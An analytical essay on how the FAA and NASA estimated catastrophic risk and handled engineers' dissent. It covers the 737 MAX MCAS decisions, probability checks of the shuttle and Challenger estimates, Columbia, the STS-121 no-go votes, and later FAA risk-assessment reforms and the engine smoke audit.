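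Elwell's knowledge matters because the board that assessed the risk could not ground the aircraft. The administrator could, but he may never have heard about the risk. If the estimate never left Seattle, nobody with the power to ground the fleet considered it. But the lack of evidence that senior officials knew is not good evidence that they didn't, because Senate Commerce Committee investigators reported that the FAA's senior leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes.

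### The FAA's defense

Dickson had to defend decisions that other people had made. When DeFazio asked him at the hearing whether the FAA should have grounded the aircraft after the Lion Air crash, he replied that at the time "we really didn't know what the root cause" was.

His written answers undercut this. He wrote that after the accident the FAA knew that a faulty sensor had sent wrong information to the flight computer, and that MCAS had responded by pushing the nose down. The agency had already concluded that MCAS needed a new design when it issued the directive. House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure staff treated these answers as a reversal, and they were right about the main point. The analysis examined how MCAS would respond to a sensor that failed high, so the analysts can't have been in much doubt about which system to study.

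A weaker version of Dickson's claim is still true. In December 2018 nobody had fully explained why the Lion Air crew lost control, and Indonesia's investigators needed a year to finish their report. Dickson said that early evidence also pointed to problems with crew performance and maintenance, and that the accident would not have happened if either had gone differently. But this uncertainty was not a reason to keep the MAX flying. If the FAA didn't know how far the crew's mistakes explained the crash, it also didn't know how often other crews would fail, which was the most important number in its estimate.

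Dickson's second argument was that the analysis was not the FAA's "sole decision-making tool," because it existed to help a board of experts. This fairly describes how the method was supposed to work, and experts may have good reasons to depart from a calculated result. But the board did not depart from it here, and Dickson did not identify any other analysis that supported the decision.

He also wrote that the FAA "would never accept a risk of additional accidents without taking immediate action," and pointed to the directive and the redesign. The FAA did act quickly on both, but its projection of further crashes already took the directive into account. An agency that sets a limit of three expected deaths during a correction accepts some risk of another accident, as it must unless it grounds every aircraft with a serious defect. Dickson told the committee that any suggestion of an acceptable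 level of accidents did not reflect the FAA's employees. His defense would have been stronger if he had acknowledged that the FAA accepts some risk and explained why it considered this one small enough.

Bahrami gave the most direct defense. He agreed that the FAA had let the changes wait and had relied on pilots in the meantime, since "pilots are part of the system." Regulators rely on pilots to handle many kinds of failure, so his position was not unusual, but it lacked evidence about how well pilots would handle this particular failure.

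### 10 to 13 March 2019

After Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on Sunday, 10 March, the FAA waited three days before grounding the 737 MAX. On Monday it told regulators in other countries that it had not received the data it needed to draw conclusions or take action. By Tuesday, authorities in China, Britain, France, Germany, Australia and several other countries had grounded the plane. Elwell announced that evening that the FAA's review had found "no basis to order grounding the aircraft," and that other regulators had not supplied data to justify doing so.

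On Wednesday morning Boeing asked Bahrami to join an urgent call. By his account, Boeing showed him the traces of the two flights laid over each other, and they matched. Boeing did not yet have the flight data recorder, but its people at the crash site had found part of the mechanism that moves the flaps, in the retracted position. MCAS works only when the flaps are up, so the software could have been active. Bahrami went to Elwell's office and told him they needed to ground the fleet. The FAA did so at 3 p.m., citing the evidence from the site and newly refined satellite data.

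Some of the FAA's own engineers had wanted to act sooner. In April 2023, the inspector general reported that individual engineers, who thought the two accidents looked similar, had recommended grounding the aircraft while investigators worked on the second crash (Shepardson, 2023, *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*). One engineer made a preliminary estimate that the risk of another crash was more than 13 times what the FAA's guidelines allowed (MarketBeat, 2023). An FAA official recalled that the analysis suggested a 25 percent chance of an accident within 60 days.

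The engineer's estimate was unfinished, and the 25 percent figure is one official's recollection of it. But the two figures are roughly consistent. If the official meant the worldwide fleet, a 25 percent chance of at least one crash corresponds to

$$-\ln(1-0.25)\approx 0.29\ \text{expected crashes},$$

or about 55 deaths at 190 per crash. That is 18 times the limit of three deaths during a correction. If the engineer was using the same limit, 13 times would be 39 deaths, or a little under a 20 percent chance of a crash.

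The table compares the recalled estimate with the result of applying FAA staff's December assumptions to the 387 aircraft in service by March.

| | December assumptions | March estimate, as recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crash in 60 days | 1 in 150 | 1 in 4 |
| Expected deaths in 60 days | 1.3 | 55 |
| Chance of a crash in three days | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 70 |
| Expected deaths in three days | 0.06 | 2.7 |

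The March estimate was about 40 times as high as December's. If it was right, three more days of normal flying worldwide would have led to nearly three expected deaths, the limit that the FAA's guideline set for an entire correction period. The actual exposure was smaller because other countries were grounding their aircraft, and American airlines had only 74 of the 387 aircraft worldwide. Three days of flying by those 74 came to about 0.5 expected deaths, or a 1 in 360 chance of a crash.

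### Overruled, or waiting for data?

News reports on the inspector general's findings differ in emphasis. FLYING's *FAA Overruled Engineers on Boeing 737 Max Grounding, DOT Watchdog Says* leads with the conflict between officials and engineers, but also explains that officials were waiting for more detailed flight data. The Independent reports that officials wanted to sort out the raw data on the two crashes. Wallace's *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers’ 737 Max grounding recommendation* notes that there was also evidence against grounding, because competing data suggested that different systems were involved in the two crashes.

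These accounts are compatible. Managers heard a recommendation to ground the aircraft and decided against it because they wanted better data. In a passage of the report quoted by 2LT, a radio station, the inspector general wrote that officials at headquarters and at the Seattle certification office both "opted not to" ground the aircraft. Individual engineers in the Seattle office wanted a grounding, but the office's managers disagreed with them.

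The managers had some reason to be careful. Two crashes of the same model can have different causes, and on 10 March nobody had the second aircraft's recorder data. But the FAA's December assumptions made a shared cause plausible. Under those assumptions, MCAS had about a 1 in 83 chance of causing another crash in the time between the two accidents. At the average American accident rate, the chance that any other cause would kill everyone on a 737 MAX in the same amount of flying was about 1 in 300. The worldwide accident rate is higher, so the two explanations may have been about equally likely before considering the details of the second crash. The Ethiopian crew had reported a flight control problem soon after takeoff, much as one would expect if MCAS had misfired again.

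Even a manager who thought there was only a 50% chance that the crashes had a shared cause should have been alarmed, because halving the engineer's estimate leaves about 27 expected deaths in 60 days, nine times the limit. If the FAA grounded the aircraft and then found that the crashes were unrelated, it could lift the order within days and airlines would have lost some money, but if it waited and was wrong, people could die. In his statement, Elwell put the burden of proof on those who wanted to stop flying, as Marshall's managers had done with Thiokol's engineers in 1986.

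A three-day delay is fairly short, and the FAA changed its mind when the evidence improved. It might have taken longer if Boeing had not called. HSToday reported that the inspector general found the agency's steps after the accidents to be in line with its overall process for assessing risk, but recommended improvements to that process. This finding is only partly reassuring, because the process let managers wait for certainty while an engineer's rough estimate was far above the guideline.

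### Which decisions were overrides

In March, officials knew that some engineers wanted to ground the aircraft, and they overrode that recommendation. It is less clear that they overrode the 25 percent estimate, because the engineer had not finished it and the news accounts do not establish that Elwell or Bahrami saw it before the grounding.

In December, the board followed the result its staff gave it rather than overriding them. House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure staff do not describe anyone at the FAA recommending a grounding that month. The board also used the right kind of number, the risk before the correction rather than the lifetime total. Its mistake was closer to a misreading, because it treated a very uncertain estimate as if it were safely below the limit.

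Information also failed to reach people who needed it, which can happen without anyone rejecting a warning. Boeing apparently never gave its test pilot's simulator result to the FAA, and the FAA's projection may not have reached the acting administrator.

Both crashes had already happened when the engineers spoke up, although FLYING's summary connects the overruling of those engineers with the 346 deaths. The aircraft was still flying on 10 March because of the decision the FAA made in December, when it accepted its own estimate.

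## How the estimates compare with what happened

NASA flew the shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, Challenger on the 25th flight and Columbia on the 113th. That is one loss in about 68 flights, close to the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and far from management's 1 in 100,000. The early flights were probably more dangerous than even the engineers thought. The 737 MAX crashed a second time during a period in which the FAA's assumptions implied about 0.01 expected crashes.

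### Testing the shuttle estimates

If every flight had a 1 in 100 chance of ending in disaster, the chance of at least one loss in the first 25 flights was

$$1-0.99^{25}\approx 0.22.$$

At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight, the probability of losing a shuttle by the 25th flight was about 22 percent. At management's estimate of 1 in 100,000, it was about 0.025 percent. A loss by the 25th flight was therefore nearly 900 times as probable under the engineers' estimate as under management's.

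A likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence supports one explanation over another. If a NASA official had thought before the Challenger accident that management's figure was 100 times as likely to be right as the engineers', he or she should have favored the engineers' figure by about 9 to 1 afterward.

Over all 135 flights, the chance of at least two losses is 39 percent if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and less than one in a million if it is 1 in 100,000. The first chance is about 430,000 times the second, so the same official should now favor the engineers' estimate by more than 4,000 to 1.

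Feynman collected the engineers' estimates after Challenger, so the accident may have influenced them. The next 110 flights are a better test because they came after the estimates. At a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, NASA should have expected 1.1 losses in those flights, and it had one. At 1 in 100,000, the chance of any loss was about 1 in 900.

But almost any serious estimate would fit the record better than 1 in 100,000. The table shows how well several other risk levels fit, assuming the risk was the same on every flight.

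| Risk per flight | Chance of exactly one loss in 25 flights | Chance of exactly two losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 20% | 0.007% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% | 6% |
| 1 in 50 | 31% | 25% |
| 1 in 100 | 20% | 24% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% | 0.00009% |

One loss in the first 25 flights fits a risk of 1 in 10 per flight about as well as a risk of 1 in 100. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 5 to 1 in 1,000. Two losses in 135 flights narrow it to between 1 in 19 and 1 in 560. That is enough to conclude that management underestimated the risk by a factor of at least about 100, but not to tell whether the engineers were right to within a factor of five.

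The assumption of constant risk is also false, because NASA redesigned the booster joints after Challenger and made many other changes over the years. The full record almost rules out a constant risk of 1 in 10, but the shuttle could have started at 1 in 10 and become much safer.

### NASA's later assessments

NASA returned to probabilistic risk assessment after Challenger. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, lists the main results. NASA's first in-house assessment, in 1995, covered the propulsion system and only three of the orbiter's systems, and estimated the risk of losing the crew at 1 in 131. An unpublished analysis in 1998 gave 1 in 234. After the Columbia accident in 2003, NASA built much fuller models, which gave estimates between 1 in 61 and 1 in 90.

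The 1998 estimate was the most reassuring of these, but late that year NASA began flying external tanks with insulating foam applied without Freon, to comply with a federal rule. More foam pieces struck the orbiter during launch than before. In hindsight, NASA's analysts think the change raised the total risk by about 80 percent. Foam from the tank later punctured Columbia's wing, and the damage destroyed the vehicle during reentry.

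In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used NASA's latest model to estimate how dangerous the earlier flights had been. The model included what engineers had learned from 30 years of flying and both accidents. Hamlin changed it to match the shuttle's design at important points in its history and recalculated the risk for each.

Later estimates put the risk of the early flights much higher than 1 in 100. NASA's internal study put it at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, including Challenger's last, according to a newspaper account relayed in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011). Hamlin's paper, presented later in 2011, gave 1 in 12 for the first flight, according to *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015). The difference between 1 in 9 and 1 in 12 is small compared with the uncertainty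 in either figure. By the end of the program, the estimated risk was 1 in 90.

Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights. Engineers often expect a new machine to become a little safer with each flight as they find and fix its faults, but NASA had not been fixing the faults that mattered most. The risk therefore fell in steps, mainly after the accidents. The redesign after Challenger cut the estimated risk by about 40 percent, which still left it at roughly 1 in 17.

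### Was it really 1 in 10?

If the hindsight figures are right, even the engineers' estimate was about ten times too low for the early flights, and management's was about 10,000 times too low. With a risk of 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 15, NASA would have had about a 7 percent chance of reaching Challenger's last launch without a loss.

That could mean the hindsight figures are too high. They imply 2.6 expected losses in the first 25 flights. Even if every later flight had only the 1 in 90 risk of the last ones, the expected total would be 3.8 losses, and NASA had two. On those figures, the chance of two or fewer losses was about one in four, and lower if some of the later flights were riskier than 1 in 90, as Hamlin's results indicate. The record is a little better than the model implies, but two losses are too few to reject the model.

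The model's builders also knew which parts had failed, and analysts who have just seen foam destroy an orbiter may overestimate how often foam would have done so in 1981. Benjamin and colleagues tried to work out what risk NASA could have calculated without what it learned from the accidents. They reset the model's risks from booster failure and debris to their much lower modern values, as if neither accident had revealed a problem. By their estimate, the actual risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found at the time. If the actual risk was 1 in 10, such an assessment would have given about 1 in 50. So a careful analyst in 1985 could have estimated twice the risk that the engineers did without foreseeing either accident.

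Near misses give some support to the higher risk estimates. *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) lists problems with the boosters' gas seals on 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger's last, a count that seems to include the nozzle joints as well as the main joints. In December 1983, two of a shuttle's computers failed as the crew prepared to return to Earth, and leaking fuel started a fire in the rear of the vehicle during landing. In July 1985, faulty temperature sensors caused a main engine to shut down less than six minutes after launch, and a shuttle had to enter an emergency orbit.

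Even the flight software, whose developers Feynman had praised, contained serious faults. Orr, who had helped test it, describes one found by engineers in the summer of 1984 that could have disrupted the timing of the commands that separated the boosters from the shuttle. A launch attempt that June had ended six seconds before liftoff for an unrelated reason. If the shuttle had flown that day, Orr estimates a 1 in 6 chance that the error would have occurred, leaving the crew four seconds to switch to the backup system. Hamlin's model put the risk of a fatal software error on the first flight at 1 in 600, more than 160 times management's claimed risk from all causes of loss combined.

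Nobody can turn a list of close calls directly into a probability, because someone has to judge how close each one came.

John Shannon, who managed the shuttle program in 2011, said of the hindsight figures that "there was no way to know at the time," as Pearlman reported. That is true of the exact number but too generous as a general defense, because the 1983 review for the Air Force had used the record of earlier rockets to estimate the risk at about 1 in 35. That was the closest to the hindsight figure of the estimates NASA had before the Challenger accident. Benjamin and colleagues also classify the risks behind the Challenger and Columbia accidents as underappreciated rather than unknown, since engineers already knew that cold could stop an O-ring from sealing and that foam could damage the orbiter.

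### One crash where the FAA expected a hundredth of one

The FAA's assumptions implied about 0.012 crashes in the period after the first accident, up to and including the second. The second accident made the actual number one, more than 80 times the expected number, but a single crash could easily exaggerate the error. With one crash, the 95 percent confidence interval for the expected number runs from 0.025 to 5.6. Even the low end is about twice the FAA's figure, and would mean about 32 crashes over the life of the fleet instead of 15.

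The range is too wide to tell how many crashes an unrepaired fleet would have had. But it supports the view of House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure staff that the number may have been much higher than the FAA projected.

The FAA's assumed rate of false MCAS activations was close to what happened. It implied about 1.2 activations between the crashes, and investigators know of one. For the 17 months before the Lion Air crash, the same rate gives about 1.8 if the fleet grew steadily to 240 aircraft. There were two, on consecutive flights of the same aircraft. The later period is a real test of the rate, but the earlier one is a weak test because the FAA may have used those two flights to set it.

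The assumption about pilots did much worse. In the three known emergencies, one Lion Air crew landed safely the day before the first accident, and the other two crews lost their aircraft. If each crew had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance that at least two of the three would fail was

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99)+(0.01)^3\approx 0.0003,$$

or about 1 in 3,400. If one crew in 10 fails, the chance is 1 in 36, and if half of them do, it is even.

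This comparison is unfair to the FAA because its estimate was for pilots who had received the emergency directive, and neither Lion Air crew had. Only the Ethiopian Airlines crew had, which leaves one emergency and one crash. The chance of that outcome is 1 percent under the FAA's assumption and 10 percent if one crew in 10 fails. The evidence therefore still favors the higher rate by a factor of ten, but one case isn't enough to distinguish a failure rate of one in two from certain failure.

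The three cases are not a random sample either, because people studied these flights only after a crash. Other crews may have handled false activations that never became public. But at a failure rate of 1 in 100, two failures would be typical only if there had been about 200 activations by March 2019, and the FAA's own activation rate implies only three. With 200 activations, the pilots would have performed as well as the FAA assumed, but the software would have misfired more than 60 times as often, so the projection of 15 crashes would still have been far too low.

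The FAA engineer's rough estimate of March 2019, recalled as a 25 percent chance of a crash within 60 days, works out to about one crash per 220 aircraft-years. By then there had been two crashes in about 280 aircraft-years, or one per 140. The December assumptions implied one per 9,350, so the engineer's estimate was much closer to the record and, if anything, slightly optimistic. It deserves limited credit as a prediction, because the engineer already knew about both crashes and the grounding prevented any test of it.

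### Cases chosen by their outcome

In both cases, the more pessimistic expert estimate was closer to the truth, and it was probably still too optimistic. But people remember these two disputes because they ended in disaster, and disasters happen mostly where the pessimists had good reason to worry, so the two cases don't show that pessimists are usually right in such disputes.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 engineering programs, the managers of each program put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 and the engineers put it at 1 in 10. If the managers are correct for 900 of the programs and the engineers are correct for the other 100, the first group would have about one disaster and the second about ten. An investigator who studied only those 11 or so disasters would find that the engineers were right in about ten of them, even though the managers were right in 90% of the programs.

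The investigator would be correct to say of any one disaster that the engineers had probably been right, but wrong to apply that finding to the 989 programs where nothing went wrong. Findings from the shuttle and 737 MAX disasters have the same limitation.

Selection also affects how harshly to judge the FAA's estimate. The review board's form implied about a 1 in 95 chance of another crash before the new software arrived. If the FAA makes 95 decisions at that level of risk, it should expect one crash even if every estimate is perfect. The crash alone is therefore weaker evidence of a bad estimate than it seems. The case against the 1 in 100 assumption is stronger because the Boeing test pilot had also failed in the simulator, years before either accident.

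A fair test would need risk estimates collected without regard to how they turned out. The closest thing in Benjamin and colleagues is a table of 19 launch systems, including successful ones, that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Counting only each system's first five launches, about 28 percent failed, compared with about 7 percent of all launches. This is good evidence that new rockets are more dangerous than mature ones, and a reason to expect the shuttle's early flights to be riskier than its average. But the table contains no forecasts, so it can't show whether the people who expected failures were better at predicting them.

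The same authors compare predicted and actual meltdown rates for nuclear power. A major American study in the 1970s estimated one core meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012, there had been three meltdown accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, four times the predicted rate. However, the forecast was for American reactors, and only one of the three accidents, Three Mile Island, happened in the United States.

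Apollo, which landed six crews despite the analysts' reported estimate of less than 5 percent, is a case where the pessimists did badly.

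## What NASA and the FAA changed, and how later disagreements were handled

After Challenger, NASA resumed calculating the risk of losing a shuttle, but it gave engineers a formal way to take a disagreement to the agency's top leaders only after it had lost a second crew. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA agreed to improve its risk analysis, and it published draft guidance in March 2025. By then its staff had disagreed over another hazard on the same aircraft.

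### Columbia

In 1988, a National Research Council committee urged NASA to estimate how likely failures were instead of only listing them. NASA published a guide to probabilistic risk assessment for its managers in 2002. In 2022, the National Academies cited NASA and the US nuclear regulator as models for the FAA, partly because both had adopted methods for estimating how often people make mistakes.

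Better methods did not prevent the loss of the shuttle Columbia. On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after launch, insulating foam broke off the external tank and punctured the left wing. The shuttle broke apart on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven crew members. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, published that August, devoted a chapter to the similarities with Challenger.

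Foam had come off the tank on more than 80 percent of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures, although the design allowed no foam loss. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers decided not to classify this as an anomaly, much as Marshall had stopped classifying O-ring erosion as one, and shuttle flights continued.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing, but the managers running the mission did not obtain them. The board pointed out that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when the managers should have had to prove it was safe. The engineers couldn't prove it was unsafe without pictures. They had a computer model of debris damage, but its makers had calibrated it on pieces hundreds of times smaller than the one that hit Columbia. The O-ring data in 1986 had also stopped well short of the conditions at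 launch.

The board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. New rules after Challenger had left the same people to manage the schedule and budget and to decide which technical problems were acceptable.

### A separate line of authority

The board's main organizational remedy was an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements, approve every waiver, decide what counted as an anomaly, and independently verify that each launch was ready. It would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. With such an authority in place, Mulloy could not have waived the O-ring constraint six times on his own.

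After some early reorganization, NASA settled on three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and crew health. Their staff work alongside each program but report to their own chiefs, not to the program's manager.

NASA also added a procedure for dissent to its management rules. Someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or file a formal dissenting opinion. If they file one, the two sides write a joint account of the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and take it to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's administrator. The joint account makes it harder for a manager to soften someone else's objection or to leave it out entirely, as Mulloy and Reinartz did when they phoned Aldrich about the parachutes.

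The procedure works only if someone is willing to start it. Thiokol's engineers stayed silent when Reinartz asked for objections, and a form might not have changed that.

### The "no-go" votes on STS-121

Shuttles returned to flight in July 2005, and on the first launch a piece of foam weighing about a pound came off the tank but missed the orbiter. NASA stopped flying again and removed the long foam ramp that had shed it. The agency left the ice/frost ramps, dozens of smaller foam wedges that kept ice from forming on brackets outside the tank. Engineers had not yet found a better design for these ramps, and program managers did not want to make two large changes to the tank's shape at once.

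NASA rated the danger from these ramps as "probable" and "catastrophic," meaning that a disaster was likely at some point in the rest of the program if the ramps stayed as they were. This is another risk expressed in words, and it covers a series of flights, not one. NASA planned roughly 17 more flights at the time. If "probable" meant an even chance of losing an orbiter over all of them, the risk on each flight was

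$$1-0.5^{1/17}\approx 0.04.$$

NASA held the readiness review for the next flight, STS-121, in June 2006. The agency's head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, voted "no-go" and recorded their votes in writing. They wanted NASA to redesign the ramps before flying again.

Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, heard their case and decided to launch. He gave his reasons publicly:

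- **The crew had a refuge.** Astronauts could inspect the heat shield in orbit. If they found serious damage, they could wait on the International Space Station for another shuttle. Griffin therefore saw the foam as a risk to the vehicle and the program more than to the crew.
- **Delay had a cost.** The shuttles were due to retire in 2010, and NASA needed them to finish the station. Waiting for new ramps would squeeze the remaining flights together and create more schedule pressure later.

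Griffin also said that he would move to shut the program down if NASA lost another orbiter. O'Connor and Scolese did not appeal. In a joint statement, they repeated their view that NASA should fix the ramps first, but agreed that the crew could return safely and said the agency was accepting the risk with its "eyes wide open."

Discovery launched on 4 July, after two delays for weather and a last-minute inspection of a crack in the foam. It lost only small amounts of foam and landed safely on 17 July.

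In this case the head of NASA overrode the dissent, whereas in 1986 officials at that level had never heard the engineers' objection. The decision also left a record that outsiders can examine, with names and reasons on both sides. Dissent does not seem to have ended anyone's career, since Scolese later served as NASA's acting administrator.

The safe landing was very weak evidence about who was right. If O'Connor and Scolese were correct and the risk was 4 percent, as in the calculation above, the flight still had a 96 percent chance of succeeding. If the ramps were far safer than they feared, with a risk of 1 in 1,000, the chance was 99.9 percent. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely before the launch should have moved only to about 51 to 49 in favor of the lower risk afterward. The amount of foam that came off the ramps was better evidence.

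It is fairer to judge Griffin's decision by his reasons, which hold up only in part. The refuge gave the crew protection that Columbia's crew had lacked, but only if the shuttle survived any damage during launch and the inspection found it. A rescue shuttle would also have flown with the same kind of ramps. If each launch had an independent 4 percent chance of serious damage, both shuttles would suffer it about once in 600 attempts. But damage to Discovery would have been a strong sign that the ramps were worse than anyone had thought, and NASA would have had to launch the rescue anyway.

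Griffin's argument about the schedule is harder to judge. The Columbia board had criticized NASA for letting a deadline for the station influence its decisions about foam, and Griffin was again weighing the risk from foam against the station's schedule. But a delay can make later flights more dangerous, and he stated this trade-off openly. Reasonable people could have decided either way. NASA did fly redesigned ramps two years later.

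### What reviewers asked of the FAA

The FAA declined to discuss its 737 MAX analysis with the National Academies' committee, so the committee had to assess TARAM without the FAA's account of the case that had prompted the review. FAA staff did say they would welcome suggestions for improving the method.

The National Academies committee proposed comparing the guideline with a range instead of a single estimate. Under this advice, the December 2018 estimate would have been a range. The board can accept the risk with some confidence if the whole range lies below the guideline, and reject it if the whole range lies above. If the guideline falls inside the range, the board can't decide from the analysis alone. The committee suggested that analysts then collect more data, or that the board put more weight on safety margins and backups.

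For MCAS, the guideline of three deaths was well inside such a range, because some plausible assumptions about pilots put the estimate above three and others put it below. Collecting data would have meant testing crews in simulators. If the board had looked for a backup, it would have found that MCAS relied on a single sensor.

The committee found another gap in how the board decided what was urgent. Under the Seattle office's manual, the board was supposed to consider several factors besides the calculated risk when deciding whether a defect was unsafe, such as whether one failure could cause a catastrophe. But for deciding how quickly to act, the manual included only two numbers, the 90-day risk and the time until expected deaths reached the limit. On paper, MCAS's dependence on one sensor could therefore be a reason to require a fix but not to hurry. The committee asked for national guidance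 covering both decisions.

TARAM also had no proper way to assess how reliably crews would act in a given situation. Analysts in the nuclear industry often start with error rates from simulators and adjust them for training, fatigue and stress. According to The Columbian, the committee asked the FAA to begin a similar effort "to quantify the human performance of flight, maintenance, and cabin crews."

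TARAM estimates are hard to check against experience because accidents are rare and the FAA tries to prevent them. The committee therefore asked the agency to study independent peer review of both the calculations and the decisions based on them. It also wanted the FAA to have more than one expert in the method. The Columbian reported that the agency relied on a single "super-expert," which left few people able to catch that expert's mistakes.

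In 2023 the Department of Transportation's inspector general added seven recommendations, which HSToday lists. One was to document how the FAA makes urgent decisions such as grounding a fleet. Others were to update the TARAM handbook with current data, including international data, check whether its guidelines still suited the agency's needs, and train the engineers who do the analysis and the managers who review it. The FAA agreed to all seven and gave completion dates, according to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*.

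### What the FAA has carried out

| Recommendation | Evidence of action by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Account for uncertainty | Draft handbook recommends repeating the calculation with high and low inputs |
| Measure how crews perform | Draft handbook names human reliability as an input to vary |
| Set up independent peer review | Unclear |
| Document how grounding decisions are made | Unclear |
| Update the TARAM handbook | Draft published in March 2025 |
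| Require integrated system safety assessments | New rule in August 2024 |

The rule in the last row, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments*, standardizes how manufacturers assess the safety of an aircraft's systems before certification. The FAA had opened the rulemaking in 2022, so the inspector general's recommendation did not prompt it.

MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025) reported that the FAA had released its draft handbook for public comment along with a policy statement. The National Academies had asked for a protocol on uncertainty within 18 months of their 2022 report, so even the draft was at least nine months late. The FAA does not appear to have issued a final version by late 2026, which would leave the 2011 handbook in force.

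The FAA's draft *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* says that an analyst who has to rely on judgment should test how much the result depends on it, particularly when uncertainty is high, the outcome would be severe, or the estimate is above two-thirds of the guideline. The December 2018 analysis of MCAS would have met all three conditions. The FAA's estimate was 2.01, just above two-thirds of the three-death guideline, which is 2.00. The draft lists the probability that people will fail as a typical input to vary, and that input had the weakest support in 2018.

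Analysts would also have to record the source of each input, their confidence in it, and whether the manufacturer had done the analysis. A reader of the 2018 form could not tell how the FAA had arrived at 1 crew in 100, which the new rules would have required analysts to explain.

In other ways the draft falls short of what the National Academies proposed. The committee wanted analysts to combine all the important uncertainties, but the draft advises varying only one or two inputs and warns against setting every input to its worst value. It also advises against deliberately cautious estimates. This advice is reasonable because caution about hundreds of parts helped make the Apollo estimates useless. But the MCAS estimate depended mainly on one uncertain input, and a single best guess for such an input can be far below the average of the plausible values. The draft's section on engineering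 judgment does not say what the board should do when the high estimate exceeds the guideline but the best estimate does not.

The draft keeps the limit of three expected deaths during a correction. The accompanying policy, the FAA's *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*, says that a TARAM result does not by itself determine whether an aircraft is unsafe, and that the FAA can sometimes issue a directive before anyone has done the calculation. It leaves engine problems to a separate guidance document, and the FAA's next major dispute over the 737 MAX was about the plane's engines.

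### Smoke from the load reduction device

The 737 MAX's engines have a load reduction device, which lets some bolts separate if damage leaves the engine badly unbalanced. This reduces vibration that could harm the wing. It can also release more than a quart of oil into the system that supplies air to the cabin and cockpit.

This happened on two Southwest Airlines flights in 2023, both after bird strikes. In March, smoke filled the cabin of an aircraft leaving Havana. Boeing's safety review board decided the incident was not a safety concern. In December, smoke filled the cockpit of a flight leaving New Orleans, and the pilot had trouble seeing beyond the first officer a few feet away. Both aircraft landed safely. Boeing told the FAA in January 2024 that the second incident did not meet its criteria for a safety issue either, then reversed its position three days later, according to AviationPros'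 *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*.

The FAA's accident investigators wanted an emergency directive to prevent a bird strike soon after takeoff from filling the cockpit with smoke. According to FODNews, it would have told crews not to feed engine air to the cabin until they reached about 3,000 feet. Boeing had left MCAS out of the 737 MAX pilots' manuals, and SupplyChainBrain's *FAA Examines Boeing 737 Smoke Risks After Bird Strikes* reports that the investigators also urged the FAA to check that those manuals adequately described every novel feature of the plane.

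The Corrective Action Review Board met on 26 November 2024 and rejected the new takeoff procedure. It argued that the change would give pilots more to do during one of the busiest parts of a flight and could create new dangers. It preferred to wait for software that would automatically close a valve and keep the smoke out. The FAA announced the same day that the problem did not warrant immediate action.

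A rough calculation supports the board's argument. The device had activated twice in about three years, so at that rate the FAA should have expected about 2.4 more activations between the board's meeting and mid-2028, when airlines should have the new software. If one activation in 100 ended in a crash, the expected number of crashes would be 0.024. The 612 American aircraft with these engines would make about 3.3 million takeoffs in the same period, at 1,500 flights a year each. If the new procedure caused one crash in 140 million takeoffs, it would cause about as many crashes as the smoke.

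But the conclusion depends on the 1 in 100 rate, which is invented. With 139 people on board, as on the New Orleans flight, that rate gives 3.3 expected deaths, slightly above the limit TARAM uses. If one activation in ten ended in a crash, the figure would be 33. The two safe landings are little evidence of which rate is right, because two crews in a row would land safely a quarter of the time even if half of all such events ended in a crash. It is also unclear whether the board had any estimate of the danger from the extra workload. The board was again weighing a rare emergency against an assumption about what pilots could handle.

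### The inspector general's audit

The inspector general opened an audit in 2025 because of the two smoke incidents and the disagreement between FAA offices over how to respond, according to AirlineGeeks' *FAA Faces Another 737 MAX Audit*. That June, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, issued an urgent recommendation on the device because it was concerned that crews were not fully aware of the hazard.

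DOT OIG published the audit, *FAA Followed Its Policy When Responding to Fume Events*, on 21 April 2026. The full title adds that "further assessment is warranted." Auditors found that the review board had not addressed all of the accident investigators' safety concerns. The investigators had complained that the FAA's risk assessment process "relied too heavily on human judgement" and that its methodology "may not be conservative enough," as AviationPros reported.

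The inspector general was relaying the investigators' criticisms, which may not refer to TARAM because there is separate guidance for engines. They still resemble the findings of the earlier reviews by the National Academies and the inspector general. The remark about conservatism also conflicts with the draft handbook, which discourages deliberately cautious estimates. The two positions can be reconciled if analysts report an honest range and the board is cautious about the upper end, but the FAA would have to tell the board to do that.

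The FAA accepted all four of the audit's recommendations and planned to carry them out over the following months. They included warning pilots about the device, making sure airlines train crews for smoke in the cockpit, and tracking the schedule for the permanent fix. Simulators could not reproduce the smoke, so pilots could learn the checklist but not practice it under realistic conditions. The agency defended the board itself, saying it "continues to serve as an effective tool."

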